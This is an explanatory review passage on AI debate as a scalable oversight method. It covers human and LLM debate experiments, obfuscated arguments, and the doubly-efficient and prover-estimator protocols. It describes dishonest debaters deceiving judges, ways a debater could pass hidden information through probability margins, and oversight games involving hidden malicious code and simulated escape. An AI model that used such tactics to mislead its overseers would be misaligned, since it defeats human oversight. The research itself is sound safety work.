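The small drop in accuracy was not statistically significant. When a stricter scheme encouraged judges to abstain unless they were at least 75% sure, the share of wrong answers was nearly the same with and without arguments. Poorly written arguments are unlikely to explain this, since two raters scored the arguments above seven out of ten on average. The study had so few judges that it could have missed a small benefit, but the results show no sign of one.

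### Live debates with a hidden story

The positive result came a year later, at the same university and with the same dataset. Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023), in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, recruited 19 people, 12 of them undergraduates on the university's debate team, who took turns as debaters and judges. Two debaters who had read the story each defended one answer to a judge who never saw it. Debaters had 750 characters per turn, of which up to 250 could be quotation. The software marked real quotes in yellow, so the judge knew which words came from the story.

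After each round, the judge stated a probability for each answer, asked questions if they wished, and chose whether to continue. The judge's score was

score = log₂(p) − 0.05t

where p is the final probability on the correct answer and t is the number of extra rounds. A judge who says 50% and stops at once scores −1. One who takes two extra rounds and ends 90% sure scores about −0.25 if right and −3.42 if wrong. The rule rewards honest probabilities and makes long debates slightly costly. The debaters were scored on the final probability of their own answers, and leaderboards ranked everyone.

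In the consultancy condition, a single adviser defended one answer, which was wrong in half the cases. The adviser had twice the space per turn, so a judge could see as much text per round as in a debate.

| | Human debate | Human consultancy |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions | 154 | 96 |
| Judge accuracy | 84% | 74% |
| Average rounds | 2.7 | 4.0 |
| Share of the story quoted | 3.5% | 5.8% |
| Average judge score | −0.89 | −1.24 |

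Debates were shorter than consultancies, and their judges were more accurate. Under the scoring rule, the average consultancy judge would have scored better by answering 50% at the start. Dishonest consultants fooled their judges 40% of the time. Michael and colleagues put the highest achievable accuracy at about 92.5%, because some questions were flawed or arguable, and debate came within 8.5 points of that.

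The ten-point advantage is uncertain. The reported p-value is 0.04, and a rough 95% interval calculated from the sample sizes runs from about zero to 21 points. Michael and colleagues also added consultancy only in June 2023, four months after the debates began, so the mix of participants differed between the two conditions. The difference remained statistically significant after adjusting for who was judging, but barely (p = 0.049).

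### Where the judges went wrong

Michael and colleagues read every human session that ended in a wrong verdict and tagged the causes, often more than one per session. The most common problem in consultancy, present in 52% of the errors, was that the judge never got the decisive evidence from a dishonest adviser. Judges learned to ask for passages from parts of the story the adviser had avoided, while advisers learned to seem cooperative and say that the story held no evidence for the other answer.

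An opponent mostly removes that problem, and the errors in debate had different causes. In 46% of them, the honest debater failed to use important evidence. In 38%, the judge missed a clear point that the honest debater made. A third of the errors came from stopping too soon, either after a single round or right after the judge switched sides, before anyone could answer the judge's new reasoning. Requiring one more round could prevent some of these.

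These percentages describe only about two dozen wrong verdicts in each condition, but they bear on whether debate would improve as debaters did. Better debaters would miss less evidence, while better advisers would presumably hide it more skilfully. Dishonest debaters would improve too, however, and the error counts don't show whether they or honest debaters would gain more.

The 2018 rule that a debater caught lying must lose did not work well for human debaters. Honest debaters sometimes misread the story, and at least one lied on purpose because it seemed like a good tactic. Michael and colleagues therefore asked judges only for the probability that each answer was correct. The judges still usually turned against anyone they caught in an obvious lie.

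### GPT-4 takes the debaters' seats

Michael and colleagues also had OpenAI's GPT-4 play the debaters and the consultant, with people still judging. Debate no longer had an advantage. Judges were right in 78% of 87 debates and 80% of 76 consultancies.

GPT-4 was a poor debater. It quoted less than half as much new material per round as people did and often repeated itself, and judges rated it much worse at engaging with the opponent's points. In GPT-4 consultancies, judges were right 87% of the time when it defended the wrong answer and 74% of the time when it defended the right one, because it lied clumsily enough to reveal that the answer was wrong.

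Michael and colleagues saw a trend across their four conditions. Replacing GPT-4 with skilled people raised judges' accuracy from 78% to 84% in debate and lowered it from 80% to 74% in consultancy. If the trend continued, debate would become more valuable as models improved, as a method for supervising stronger systems must. But the trend rests on only two data points for each method, and the GPT-4 results did not differ significantly from the human ones. GPT-4 had also been trained to be helpful and honest, so the comparison does not separate skill at arguing from willingness to deceive.

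### Why the results differ

The three New York University studies used the same kind of question, but little else stayed the same:

| | Arguments only, 2022 | With counter-arguments, 2022 | Live debates, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge's access to the story | Full text | Full text | Debaters' quotes only |
| Time | 90 seconds | 5 minutes per judgment | No limit |
| Judge's questions | None | None | After every round |
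| Debaters | Freelance writers | Freelance writers | Mostly university debaters |
| Comparison | Story and quotes | Story and quotes | One adviser, wrong half the time |

The last row matters most because the two studies tested different things, so their results can both be right. In 2022 Parrish and colleagues tested whether arguments add anything to quotes, while in 2023 Michael and colleagues tested whether two opposed advisers are better than one unreliable adviser. No judge in the 2023 study saw the quotes without the arguments, so the study did not measure how much the arguing itself contributed. The amount of evidence does not explain debate's advantage, since consultants quoted more of the story than debaters did, but the advantage might come from having both sides choose the evidence.

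Michael and colleagues also describe their consultancy as a worst-case version of RLHF. Debate's lead over open consultancy could well be smaller than ten points.

Hiding the story probably mattered too. Judges in the 2022 study could check quotes in context and skim the story themselves, so they could ignore arguments they mistrusted. In the 2023 study, judges could learn about the story only from the debaters. Time is a weaker explanation, because in the pilot for the single-argument study, accuracy hardly changed between limits of 60 and 120 seconds, and the counter-arguments were not useful even with five minutes.

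Open-ended debates also put debaters under pressure that the 2022 writers never faced, because a debater might have to defend any false claim in another round. The judge's questions helped too. When Michael and colleagues piloted debates without them, the debaters repeated the same points and left the judge's basic confusions unaddressed.

Yet the physics judges at OpenAI could also ask questions, and they had about an hour. They may have failed because of the material. Reading questions create only an information gap, while the physics puzzles come closer to a capability gap because the judge lacks the concepts. Michael and colleagues mention the difference in evidence and say that obfuscated arguments were not a significant problem in their debates. Their success therefore does not show that the problem in the earlier experiments has been solved.

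### What human debaters cannot show

Success in experiments with human debaters is informative only if the dishonest debaters tried hard and lied well. Irving and Askell warned in 2019 that people might be worse at lying because they lack practice or inclination, which would make the honest side look stronger than it is. Michael and colleagues acknowledge that there might be a dishonest strategy their debaters never found. Reading the transcripts cannot rule this out, because a reader would have to think of the missing strategy and then guess whether the judge would have believed it.

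Samuel Bowman, who also co-wrote the 2023 study, raised a concern in *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness*, a talk on the results. After months of weekly practice and feedback, judges still confidently chose the wrong answer on 6% or 7% of the questions. Student debaters occasionally happen upon arguments that cause these errors, but reinforcement learning would reward such arguments, so the error rate could rise in training even if it looks tolerable with human debaters.

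The experimenters also assigned the answers, so no debater had to choose whether to open with the truth or a lie. Like the digit experiment, these studies do not show whether training would teach a model to choose the truth.

The judges had advantages that real supervisors may lack. They learned the correct answer after every debate and could adjust. They also started almost neutral, with initial probabilities between 45% and 55% in 91% of debates. People hold firmer views about politics or medicine. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) later addressed this gap using AI debaters and claims about COVID-19.

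Some differences between human and model debaters favour models. Two copies of one model are more evenly matched than two students usually are, and a developer can save a copy of a debater for cross-examination. Human trials may therefore underestimate how well debate could work between models under good rules.

Barnes told Filan that human trials could not give strong assurance about powerful systems. If people can break a set of rules, a capable model can too, but if people fail, that is much weaker evidence that a model would also fail. The alternative was to test models as debaters, which *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024) did with the same hidden stories and verified quotes.

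## Obfuscated arguments and the protocols meant to defeat them

The rules from OpenAI's physics debates stopped dishonest debaters from dodging questions or changing what their words meant. But a dishonest debater could still answer every question clearly and win by making an argument so large that nobody could find the mistake in it. Barnes and Christiano reported this problem of obfuscated arguments in December 2020 and said they had no fix for it.

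In an obfuscated argument, both debaters know that the conclusion is false, but neither knows which few of the many steps are wrong. The honest debater can only say that each step has a small chance of being wrong.

### A number with no factors

Barnes and Christiano's example uses RSA-2048, a 2,048-bit product of two large primes. Numbers like this protect encrypted messages because nobody knows a practical way to recover the primes. But showing that such primes exist is easy, because fast tests can show that a number isn't prime without finding its factors.

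Suppose Alice claims that RSA-2048 has no factors apart from 1 and itself. She picks a number X and makes two supporting claims, that no factor lies below X and that none lies above it. She chooses X so that the mistake seems equally likely to be on either side. Bob has run a primality test, so he knows that at least one of her claims is false, but he doesn't know which. He has to guess, because if he could always tell, he could factor the number by choosing the right half again and again. If he guesses wrong, the debate moves to a range where Alice is telling the truth, and she wins.

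In the prime-counting game, which had the same structure, Bob could work out the true count in each half. Here the equivalent calculation is too hard for either debater.

Bob argues that the number has factors because it fails a primality test, and he offers a proof that primes never fail the test. He claims that a certain lemma is true and that it implies the test is reliable. Alice can reply just as Bob did, by saying that one of these claims must be wrong but she can't tell which. In both cases the judge sees a complicated argument, one debater who says it is probably sound, and another who says it probably has a flaw somewhere. Every step the judge checks in Bob's argument is correct, and so is almost every step in Alice's. If hers has a million steps and one error, a judge who checks 100 at random has a 1 in 10,000 chance of finding it. A judge who could check most of the steps wouldn't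 need a debate. The debaters could write out their full arguments, and a model trained to imitate a human checker could read them.

Barnes and Christiano didn't think this example would defeat debate. Bob's proof is visibly easier to check than a search for factors, so he could argue that someone would have noticed a flaw in it. They worried more about their physics questions, for which they could build obfuscated arguments that looked like honest ones. They wrote out two honest arguments for comparison, and each already had around 30 claims with less than half of it expanded. A judge often had to be at least 99% confident to side with the honest debater on the smallest claims.

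They also gave a general recipe for such arguments. To defend a false conclusion F, Alice picks a statement A that has an even chance of being true, and claims both "A" and "if A, then F". An if-then statement is false only when its first part is true and its second part is false. So if A is false, only her first claim is wrong, and if A is true, only her second is. She can then split each claim in the same way. After 20 rounds she has about a million claims, exactly one of which is false, and she doesn't know which one it is.

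An expert might find such an argument suspicious but be unable to explain why to the judge. In the comments on the post, Barnes gave the example of a physicist who has solved many problems and feels a certain approach will get messy. That feeling may be reliable, but it comes from experience rather than from steps a judge could follow.

### What debaters with limited computation can establish

The theorems showing that debate can decide problems in PSPACE, and in NEXP with cross-examination, assume debaters with unlimited computing power, who could factor RSA-2048. Nobody expected real models to have such power, but researchers hoped that a model's learned concepts would guide it through arguments too long for anyone to write out. Barnes and Christiano came to think this was too optimistic. They concluded that if the debaters are limited to polynomial time, a judge can trust only conclusions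 in the complexity class MA.

MA stands for Merlin–Arthur. Merlin, who may be lying, writes a proof of polynomial length. Arthur reads it, may flip coins, and decides in polynomial time whether to believe it. Some proof of a true claim convinces Arthur more than two-thirds of the time, while any purported proof of a false claim convinces him less than one-third of the time. A debater can therefore establish only what it could prove to Arthur in full, in writing. This excludes exponentially long arguments, which debate was supposed to make usable.

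The restriction also matters outside complexity theory. Barnes and Christiano thought that experts are often right to be 90% confident in a claim even when they couldn't, in a reasonable time, write an argument that a layperson could verify step by step. A trained model could be in the same position. Iterated amplification has a similar weakness, because a person may break a question into subquestions that the model cannot answer.

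They allowed that a judge can still trust an argument if it is small enough that random checking would find a single flaw, or robust enough to be right unless it has many flaws. Each of the main repairs since then has built on one of these exceptions.

### Doubly-efficient debate

Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, kept to arguments that a debater can write out in full. The honest debater then needs little more computation than the task itself takes, and the judge checks a fixed number of steps, however long the task is. This works even if the dishonest debater has unlimited computing power. In the simplest version:

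1. Alice writes out every step of her work. Some steps are ordinary computation, and others are predictions of what a person would say if asked.
2. Bob points to one step that he says is wrong.
3. The judge checks that step, asking a person if it depends on human judgement.

Alice can't hide an error here, because Bob can redo every step. For a task of T steps, the honest side's work grows only as T log T. The debaters predict human answers from what they have learned about people, so the method needs human time only for the disputed step.

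People don't always agree, so a realistic protocol has to handle randomness. Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of reviewing studies on whether caffeine helps college students learn. The reviewer is told to leave out studies with clear methodological flaws, but raters may disagree about which flaws are clear. So Alice states a probability, say 75%, that a rater would see a clear flaw in a given study. If Bob disputes this, the judge asks many raters, and Alice wins if the share who see a clear flaw is close enough to 75%.

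Alice still has to include the study in the review or leave it out, but she must not be free to choose whichever result suits her, as she could with the coin tosses in the 2018 theory. In the new protocol, each debater asks a fresh copy of the other for a random number between 0 and 1. They add the two numbers and drop any whole-number part. If the numbers are 0.62 and 0.71, the result is 0.33, which is below 0.75, so Alice records a flaw and leaves the study out. The result is truly random as long as one of the two numbers is, so neither side can control it alone.

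Small errors in many probabilities could still add up to a wrong conclusion. The theorem therefore requires that if the probabilities of human answers change by at most δ, the probability of the final answer changes by at most K times δ. The number of human ratings grows with K², and the method stops saving effort once K reaches about the square root of T. Even with K = 1, the constants in the published protocol require about 20 million ratings of the disputed step. Proofs often use large constants for simplicity, so a practical version might need far fewer ratings.

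The guarantee also covers only the verdict. The judge accepts any probability close enough to the raters' answers, and with K = 1 the margin is 1 in 600. Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026) showed in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* that Alice can use this margin to pass the judge information unrelated to the question and still win. Each report reveals very little, but the total can grow in proportion to the number of rounds. They proposed a further check for deviations that persist over many rounds, which limits how much Alice can pass on but requires more work from the judge. A debater could also choose which true facts to present and in what order, so a correct verdict doesn't show that the debate left the judge with an accurate picture.

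The more serious limitation is the length of the argument. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* (2024), a follow-up post, describes a model that has learned a fast shortcut from its training data. Justifying the shortcut in terms a person could check might take an argument as long as the data. Alice could shorten the argument by using larger steps and expanding only the one that Bob disputes. If she uses 1,000 steps and each stands for 1,000 smaller ones, she writes out 2,000 steps instead of a million. But some of the larger steps may be questions that neither debater can answer, which brings obfuscated arguments back.

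The post suggests letting Bob test whether Alice can answer such questions. In the factoring example, he could multiply two primes of his own and ask a fresh copy of Alice which range contains a factor. He knows the answer, so he can expose her if she only pretends to know. But Bob can't always create a hard problem together with its solution. For some puzzles built on cryptographic hash functions, producing even one solved example is hard. A reader also asked what would stop Alice from answering "I don't know." The reply conceded that nobody knew how to make this version work and said a better protocol was coming.

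### Prover-estimator debate

The better protocol appeared in June 2025. In prover-estimator debate, Bob no longer has to find the flaw. He is the estimator, who says how likely each of Alice's claims is to be true. Alice, the prover, then has to find a mistake in his probabilities. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, give the current rules, which in outline are:

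1. Alice answers the question yes or no, and Bob states the probability that the answer is yes.
2. Alice says whether Bob's probability is too high, too low or about right. She also breaks the claim into subclaims.
3. Bob gives probabilities for the subclaims, including how they depend on one another.
4. These new probabilities imply a probability for the original claim. If it differs from Bob's earlier figure in the direction Alice named, she gains on average by the size of the difference. If it differs in the other direction, she loses by that much.
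5. Alice picks one subclaim, and they repeat steps 2 to 4 with it.
6. At the end, a person judges the last small claim, and the score depends on how far Bob's probability was from that judgement.

Whatever Alice gains, Bob loses. The stakes rise from round to round, so the final human judgement counts most. Alice also gets a small reward at the start if a random draw from Bob's first probability matches her answer. Without this reward, she could not earn anything by telling the truth to an honest Bob.

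The factoring argument shows how this protects Bob. Suppose Alice divides the numbers into ten ranges and claims that none of them contains a factor, when in fact one does. Bob knows that her overall claim is false, so he gives it 0%. He then says that exactly one of her ten subclaims is false and that each is equally likely to be the false one. That makes each subclaim 90% likely to be true, while the probability that all ten are true is still 0%. Alice picks a range and splits it into ten again:

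| Claim under debate | Bob's probability | What his next estimates imply |
|---|---|---|
| No factor in any range | 0% | 0% |
| No factor in one of the ten ranges | 90% | 90% |
| No factor in one of the 100 smaller ranges | 99% | A person checks the claim |

Bob's estimates match at every level, so Alice gains nothing from comparing them. If she says at the end that 99% is too low, she gains 0.01 in 99 cases out of 100 and loses 0.99 in the other, which averages to zero. She could do better only if she knew where the factor was.

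A dishonest Bob can use similar tactics against an honest Alice. Suppose her claim is true and rests on 100 subclaims that must all hold, like the steps of a proof. Bob gives the claim a 0% probability of being true, saying that exactly one subclaim is false but that he doesn't know which. He therefore gives each subclaim 99%, which is consistent with his 0% for the claim and only one percentage point too low. Whichever subclaim Alice picks, she gains only 0.01 when a person confirms it.

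Bob can't do this if Alice's argument is more robust. Suppose she claims that most studies of a drug show that it works, and two-thirds of them do. To overturn this, Bob has to cast doubt on a sixth of all the studies, which is a quarter of those on Alice's side. Even if he spreads his doubt evenly across the studies on her side, he is wrong by 25 percentage points on each, and Alice gains 0.25 when a person checks one.

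The stability condition makes this difference precise. A step in an argument is ρ-stable if, whenever each subclaim has at most a probability ε of being judged wrongly,

P(wrong conclusion) ≤ ρ · ε

The drug argument has ρ = 4, and the 100-step proof has ρ = 100. Every step the debate might reach must meet the condition, and Alice must be able to answer every subclaim correctly.

Under these conditions, an honest Alice can expect a reward of at least 1/ρ^(d+1) in a debate with d levels of subclaims. For any strategy Alice uses, some Bob with comparable computing power can limit her average reward to about that amount times the share of questions she answers correctly. Wrong answers therefore reduce her reward. If a true claim has no stable argument, Alice may not be rewarded for making it, but lying still doesn't increase her reward. Brown-Cohen and colleagues describe stability as a condition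 for usefulness, not safety.

Stability also reduces the number of debates needed for training. If Alice splits each claim into ten and the debate goes five levels deep, an opponent who picks subclaims at random may catch a lie only once in 100,000 debates. With ρ = 4, about 1,000 debates are enough for a useful training signal. But the bound on Bob's computation includes a factor of 2^(3q), where q is the number of subclaims per step, and for ten subclaims this factor is about a billion. Each step can therefore use only a few subclaims, although the method works best when a claim has many pieces of evidence behind it.

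The 2025 version of the paper defined stability through conditional probabilities, and its main theorem contained an error. Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun found and fixed the error, and the 2026 version lists them as co-authors.

### Whether the protocol solves the original problem

In their post introducing the protocol, *Prover-Estimator Debate*, Brown-Cohen and Irving (2025) said they had not settled whether most questions have stable arguments. In the comments, Barnes praised the technical work but said it shouldn't substantially change anyone's view of whether obfuscated arguments are a problem. She also found the paper's title a bit misleading.

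Barnes's reason was that a judge could always stop obfuscated lies by rejecting every argument that might be obfuscated. In 2020, she and Christiano had wanted a way to tell those lies apart from honest arguments that look the same. Prover-estimator debate doesn't provide one, and she didn't think it solved the examples in their original post.

Irving agreed and added that later experiments on debate and similar methods had been too small or weak to detect obfuscated arguments. He hoped for better datasets and more trials with people. Barnes wanted those trials to test whether judges get the right answer with very high reliability, not just whether debate beats a baseline by a statistically significant margin. Jacob Pfau, who works with Irving on debate, was less convinced by her objection. He suspected that most people who knew of the problem had not realised that it only prevents judges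 from accepting some true answers, and he thought the result should be significant news to them.

Barnes and Pfau were addressing different concerns. The theorem is progress on the concern that debate would reward liars for obfuscating. It helps much less with the hope that debate could bring out everything a model knows, because the arguments accepted under it are largely the robust ones that Barnes and Christiano had already exempted.

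Barnes saw other reasons for hope. Obfuscated arguments might be hard to construct for most questions. Honest debaters might usually have a stable argument available, and those in her experiments might have lost because they didn't use enough independent evidence. Or someone might design a protocol that detects when the debaters' understanding would let them find a flaw. For example, mathematicians can quickly tell whether a proposed lemma in a primality proof is right, but they have no similar intuition about which range contains a factor.

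### The price of a fragile argument

In October 2026, Li and colleagues simplified the protocol and showed the limits of what this approach can do. Alice breaks her claim into subclaims and says which are true. Bob can then win by showing that her conclusion is too sensitive to errors in the subclaims. Otherwise, he picks a subclaim at random, favouring those that matter most to the conclusion, and the debate continues on that subclaim.

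Suppose Alice falsely claims that most published papers support a statistical assumption, and says that two-thirds of them do. She must then be lying about at least a quarter of the papers she counts as support, so Bob has at least a one-in-four chance of finding a lie by picking one of those papers at random. If she instead says that 50 out of 99 papers support it, a single lie could change the result, and Bob can object that the argument is too fragile. In either case, he doesn't need to know which papers she is lying about.

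Bob catches a lie with a probability of at least 1/ρ^d. With ρ = 4 and d = 5 levels, that is 1 in 1,024, so about 4,700 repetitions would give a 99% chance of catching it. Prover-estimator debate gives guarantees only on average over many questions, and Bob's strategy may have to depend on Alice's. The simpler protocol's guarantee holds for each question, and under it honesty is each debater's best strategy whatever the other does.

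Li and colleagues also proved that no protocol can do fundamentally better for such arguments if it treats human judgement as a black box, meaning that it can use people's answers to questions but not knowledge of how they reach them. This supports Barnes's objection, since fragile arguments require a lot of resources under every possible protocol of this kind. Some fragile arguments may not need human judges, though. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest requiring computer-checked proofs for mathematical subclaims and using debate for claims that rest on uncertain evidence.

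### How little the judge has to read

Obfuscation makes debate more work for the debaters, but the judge's work can stay small. In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen and colleagues also showed that the 23 bits their judge reads for a million-step calculation are close to the minimum. A judge who reads 19 bits, choosing each based on the previous ones, can reach at most about 524,000 different bits over all possible debates. If the answer can depend on any of a million bits in the question, the judge must be able to reach all of them, which takes at least 20 reads. Choosing bits at random barely helps, since a judge who may be wrong a third of the time still has to read at least 17.

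Reading times this short are possible for every problem that debate with a polynomial-time judge can decide, but only if the debaters have unlimited computing power. In the factoring example, Bob would first have to find the factor. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open whether so little reading would be enough with debaters who have limited computing power, and whether debates between real language models behave this way.

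### What remains unproved for real models

The protocols differ in what they assume, but nobody has shown that real models and judges meet these conditions:

- **Suitable arguments exist, and models can find them.** Doubly-efficient debate needs an argument short enough to write out, and the later protocols need a stable one. Brown-Cohen and Irving said that enough independent evidence makes an argument stable, but someone has to judge whether the evidence really is independent. Pfau proposed testing this with debates about whether a textbook uses one theorem to prove another, where only the debaters can see the proof. He was not sure what independent evidence would even look like there.
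- **The honest debater can answer its own subclaims.** A model might know that a conclusion is true through learned intuition but not know whether each step of a human-readable argument for it is correct.
- **The debaters know the same things.** A commenter asked what happens in prover-estimator debate if Alice knows where the flaw is and Bob doesn't. Irving replied that the two should be similar models and that Bob should be able to see Alice's reasoning or context. If Alice is a stronger or very different model, she may be able to hide flaws from him.
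- **Training finds the right strategies.** The proof for prover-estimator debate constructs Bob by a procedure that needs the true answers at every step, so nobody can run it. It shows that a good enough Bob exists but not that reinforcement learning would produce one. Brown-Cohen and colleagues recommend updating Bob several times for each update to Alice, so that he keeps up with her. In the protocol that Li and colleagues designed, Bob follows an explicit calculation, but only if everyone has agreed on an exact rule for combining the subclaims, which ordinary arguments rarely come with.
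- **People judge the final claims correctly.** Doubly-efficient debate allows for random disagreement between raters but not for mistakes that most of them share. Another commenter, Charlie Steiner, imagined judges who consistently find negative-sounding claims improbable. Alice writes the subclaims and chooses which to pursue, so she could exploit this. Irving called systematic bias a big issue. If people would reach the wrong answer even after examining every branch of an argument, a debate that examines one branch has no right answer to recover.

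## Debates between language models without training

By 2024, language models could argue well enough to replace human debaters, so researchers could run thousands of debates cheaply and vary the task, the debaters' skill and the judge's ability. In the studies that followed, they prompted existing models to argue and measured only the verdicts, without training any model on wins or losses.

### When only the debaters can see the evidence

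In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues reused the science-fiction stories from the human debates at New York University, again hidden from the judge. Two copies of a model read a story and defended opposite answers to a question about it over three rounds, with at most 150 words per speech. In the consultancy condition, a lone adviser had up to 300 words per speech. Software again marked the genuine quotes, and the judge was told to trust only those.

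To make the debaters more persuasive without training them, Khan and colleagues had GPT-4-Turbo, an OpenAI model, write 16 drafts of each argument. A model that could not see the story then picked the draft it rated most persuasive.

| Help given to the judge | Accuracy of model judges | Accuracy of human judges |
|---|---|---|
| None | 48% | 60% |
| One adviser | 54% | 78% |
| Debate | 76% | 88% |

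The important measure for training is how much more often a debater wins when defending the truth. When truth and falsehood have equally many defenders, this difference equals twice the judge's accuracy, minus one. With a model judge, defending the truth raised the chance of winning by 8 percentage points for an adviser in consultancy and by 52 points for a debater. Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025), in *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, propose comparing oversight methods by how much they favour truth-telling over deception, because they think the usual debate experiments do not generalise to other methods.

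The unaided judges had seen none of the story, so their scores mainly show that the questions were hard to guess. Debate's lead over consultancy is better evidence that an opponent helps. That lead was 22 points for model judges and 10 for human judges, and Michael and colleagues also found a 10-point lead when people did the debating. In both studies, though, the adviser in consultancy had to defend a wrong answer half the time.

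Khan and colleagues trained 30 people as judges and kept 21, choosing them for agreeing with one another and explaining their verdicts well. The judges' confidence helped predict whether they were right. When they could only read the debates, they were at least 75% sure on 65% of the questions, and they got 94% of those right. Letting them question the debaters made no difference. Judges most often chose wrongly because the honest model had argued weakly, usually by picking poor quotes.

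All of this relied on the marked quotes. Khan and colleagues note that without them, a dishonest debater could invent a different version of the story, and the judge would have no way to find out.

*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) extended the result to two more tasks with hidden text, using Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro for both debaters. Debate again beat consultancy and unaided answering, except that the weakest judge did no better with debate than alone. But every judge did best when it could read the hidden article, so debates like these are useful mainly when a supervisor cannot read the source.

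### When the judge can see the whole question

Kenton and colleagues also tested six tasks in which the judge saw everything the debaters saw. Five used text questions, on school mathematics, logic, common misconceptions, college subjects and graduate-level science. The sixth used college questions with images. On the text questions, the value of debate depended on the judge:

| Judge | Accuracy after debate, compared with answering alone |
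|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | Lower |
| GPT-3.5 | Higher (p = 0.037) |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | No significant difference (p = 0.1) |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | Lower |

Gemma 7B was probably too weak to learn much from the arguments, and Gemini 1.5 Pro was judging copies of itself. The other two judges are closer to a person supervising a stronger system, and debate gave them a small benefit or none.

Debate beat consultancy on all these tasks, but consultancy was a weak baseline. On the image questions, the judge did significantly worse after consultancy than with no help, so a method could beat consultancy there without helping the judge.

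Neither longer debates nor picking the most persuasive of four drafts helped. Asking judges to reason step by step before deciding tended to lower their accuracy or make no difference. Kenton and colleagues suggest that a weak judge's own reasoning may crowd out the better reasoning in the debate. They also suspect that the judges were badly prepared, since developers usually tune models to answer questions rather than assess debates.

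Debate has done even worse on expert-level questions. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied questions on which two models disagreed and one was right. When each model had to keep defending its first answer, judges were right 49.2% of the time, about the same as guessing between the two answers. When the models instead looked for the exact point on which they disagreed, and could change their answers, judges were right 62.1% of the time.

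This collaborative method assumes the models are trying to find the truth. Two models that are free to agree can agree on a falsehood, which is why the 2018 proposal set debaters against each other. Jiang and colleagues accept that their method would be vulnerable to dishonest models, but say debate would be too.

All of these debates are free-form. The debaters write ordinary prose and don't have to narrow the dispute to one small claim, as they would under the theoretical protocols. Tan, Tsyplenkov and colleagues (2026) examine the limits of this format in a further paper, *Investigating the limits of free-form debate as a scalable oversight strategy*.

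### Advisers that choose their own answers

Kenton and colleagues also used their existing transcripts to examine what would happen if the stronger model defended the answer it gave when asked directly. For consultancy, they kept only the transcripts in which the adviser happened to be defending that answer. For debate, they measured how often the judge sided with the debater defending it.

The model's own answer was right on 88% of the hidden-text questions, 84% of the other text questions and 71% of the image questions. In open consultancy, judges found its wrong answers about as convincing as its right ones. In open debate, they were a little less likely to accept right answers and much more likely to reject wrong ones.

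Yet judges were more accurate overall after open consultancy than after open debate on the hidden-text questions, and at least as accurate on the other tasks. This is because a judge can be accurate just by agreeing with a good adviser. If the adviser is right 88% of the time, a judge who always agrees will also be right 88% of the time. But that judge would reward the model's mistakes as much as its correct answers, so training on the judge's verdicts could not teach the model to distinguish them. A judge who makes more errors overall but catches more of the model's mistakes can be better for training.

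### Stronger debaters and stronger judges

To test whether debate keeps working as models improve, Khan and colleagues held a tournament between 20 debaters, built from four models with different amounts of selection and revision. The debaters that won most often also gained the most from arguing for the right answer. When each debater faced a copy of itself, judges were more accurate with the more persuasive debaters.

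In consultancy, by contrast, more persuasive advisers made judges less accurate. Khan and colleagues think this is because developers have already trained models to argue well for true answers, so selecting for persuasiveness mostly improves their arguments for false ones.

Kenton and colleagues found a weaker version of the trend for debate. On tasks where the text was hidden from the judge, more persuasive debaters led to more accurate verdicts. On tasks where the judge could see everything, persuasiveness and accuracy both varied less from debater to debater.

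Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, measured how both sides change with general ability. They treat oversight as a game between an overseer and a system that tries to defeat it, and give each model an Elo rating, the kind chess players have, for each role. An overseer rated G beats an opponent rated H with probability

p = 1 / (1 + 10^((H − G)/400))

so a player rated 400 points below its opponent wins about one game in 11. In the debate game the judge is the overseer and the debaters are its opponents. On questions about common misconceptions, the judge's rating rose with the model's general ability while the debaters' stayed flat. In another game, one model hid malicious behaviour in computer code and the other looked for it. There, general ability helped the hider more than the searcher.

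Engels and colleagues then estimated how well a chain of oversight would work, in which a trusted model oversees a somewhat stronger one, which goes on to oversee one stronger still. For a final system 400 points above the first overseer in general ability, they put the chance of success at:

| Game | Chance that oversight succeeds |
|---|---|
| Debate | 51.7% |
| Mafia, in which players look for a hidden traitor | 13.5% |
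| Hidden malicious code | 10.0% |
| Simulated escape from a company | 9.4% |

Debate did best, but it would still fail almost half the time, and its chance of success falls further for stronger systems. The flat line for debaters is also weaker evidence than it might seem, because a more capable model probably argues better for both answers, and the improvements cancel out. Nothing is hidden from the judge in these questions, so the judge's line may rise simply because more capable models know more of the answers. The ratings show that better models make better judges, but they don't measure how much the debates helped.

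### People and models as judges

People were better judges than models in Khan and colleagues' debates. Some models preferred whichever answer came in a particular position, so the researchers had them judge each debate twice, with the order of the answers swapped. The models also favoured longer arguments, so the researchers had to set strict word limits. Kenton and colleagues found that an answer's position affected judges more in debate than in the other conditions.

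In a larger comparison from October 2026, *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.5 debate itself on ten scientific and technical topics that most people know little about. In each debate, one side defended a true statement and the other a false one. Judges chose between the statements before and after reading the debate. The researchers balanced the human groups so that about half the people began with a false general belief about the topic. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* had used a similar approach for COVID-19 and climate change.

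Debate raised people's accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6% (p = 0.028), while accuracy with consultancy stayed about the same (51.3% before and 48.8% after). The evidence for debate is modest, since only 92 people were in the debate group, of whom 38 were right before and 53 after. That group also started below 50%, so some of the gain may be a drift back towards the accuracy expected from guessing. By a rough calculation, the final nine-point gap between debate and consultancy could be random variation in groups of this size.

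Combining several people's verdicts looked more promising. When Carro and colleagues grouped judges and weighted each vote by the judge's confidence, group accuracy rose from 45.8% to 65.3%. Having the judges discuss the debate before deciding did not improve accuracy.

Model judges had mixed results:

| Judge | Before the debate | After the debate | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 84.85% | 90.40% | 0.044 |
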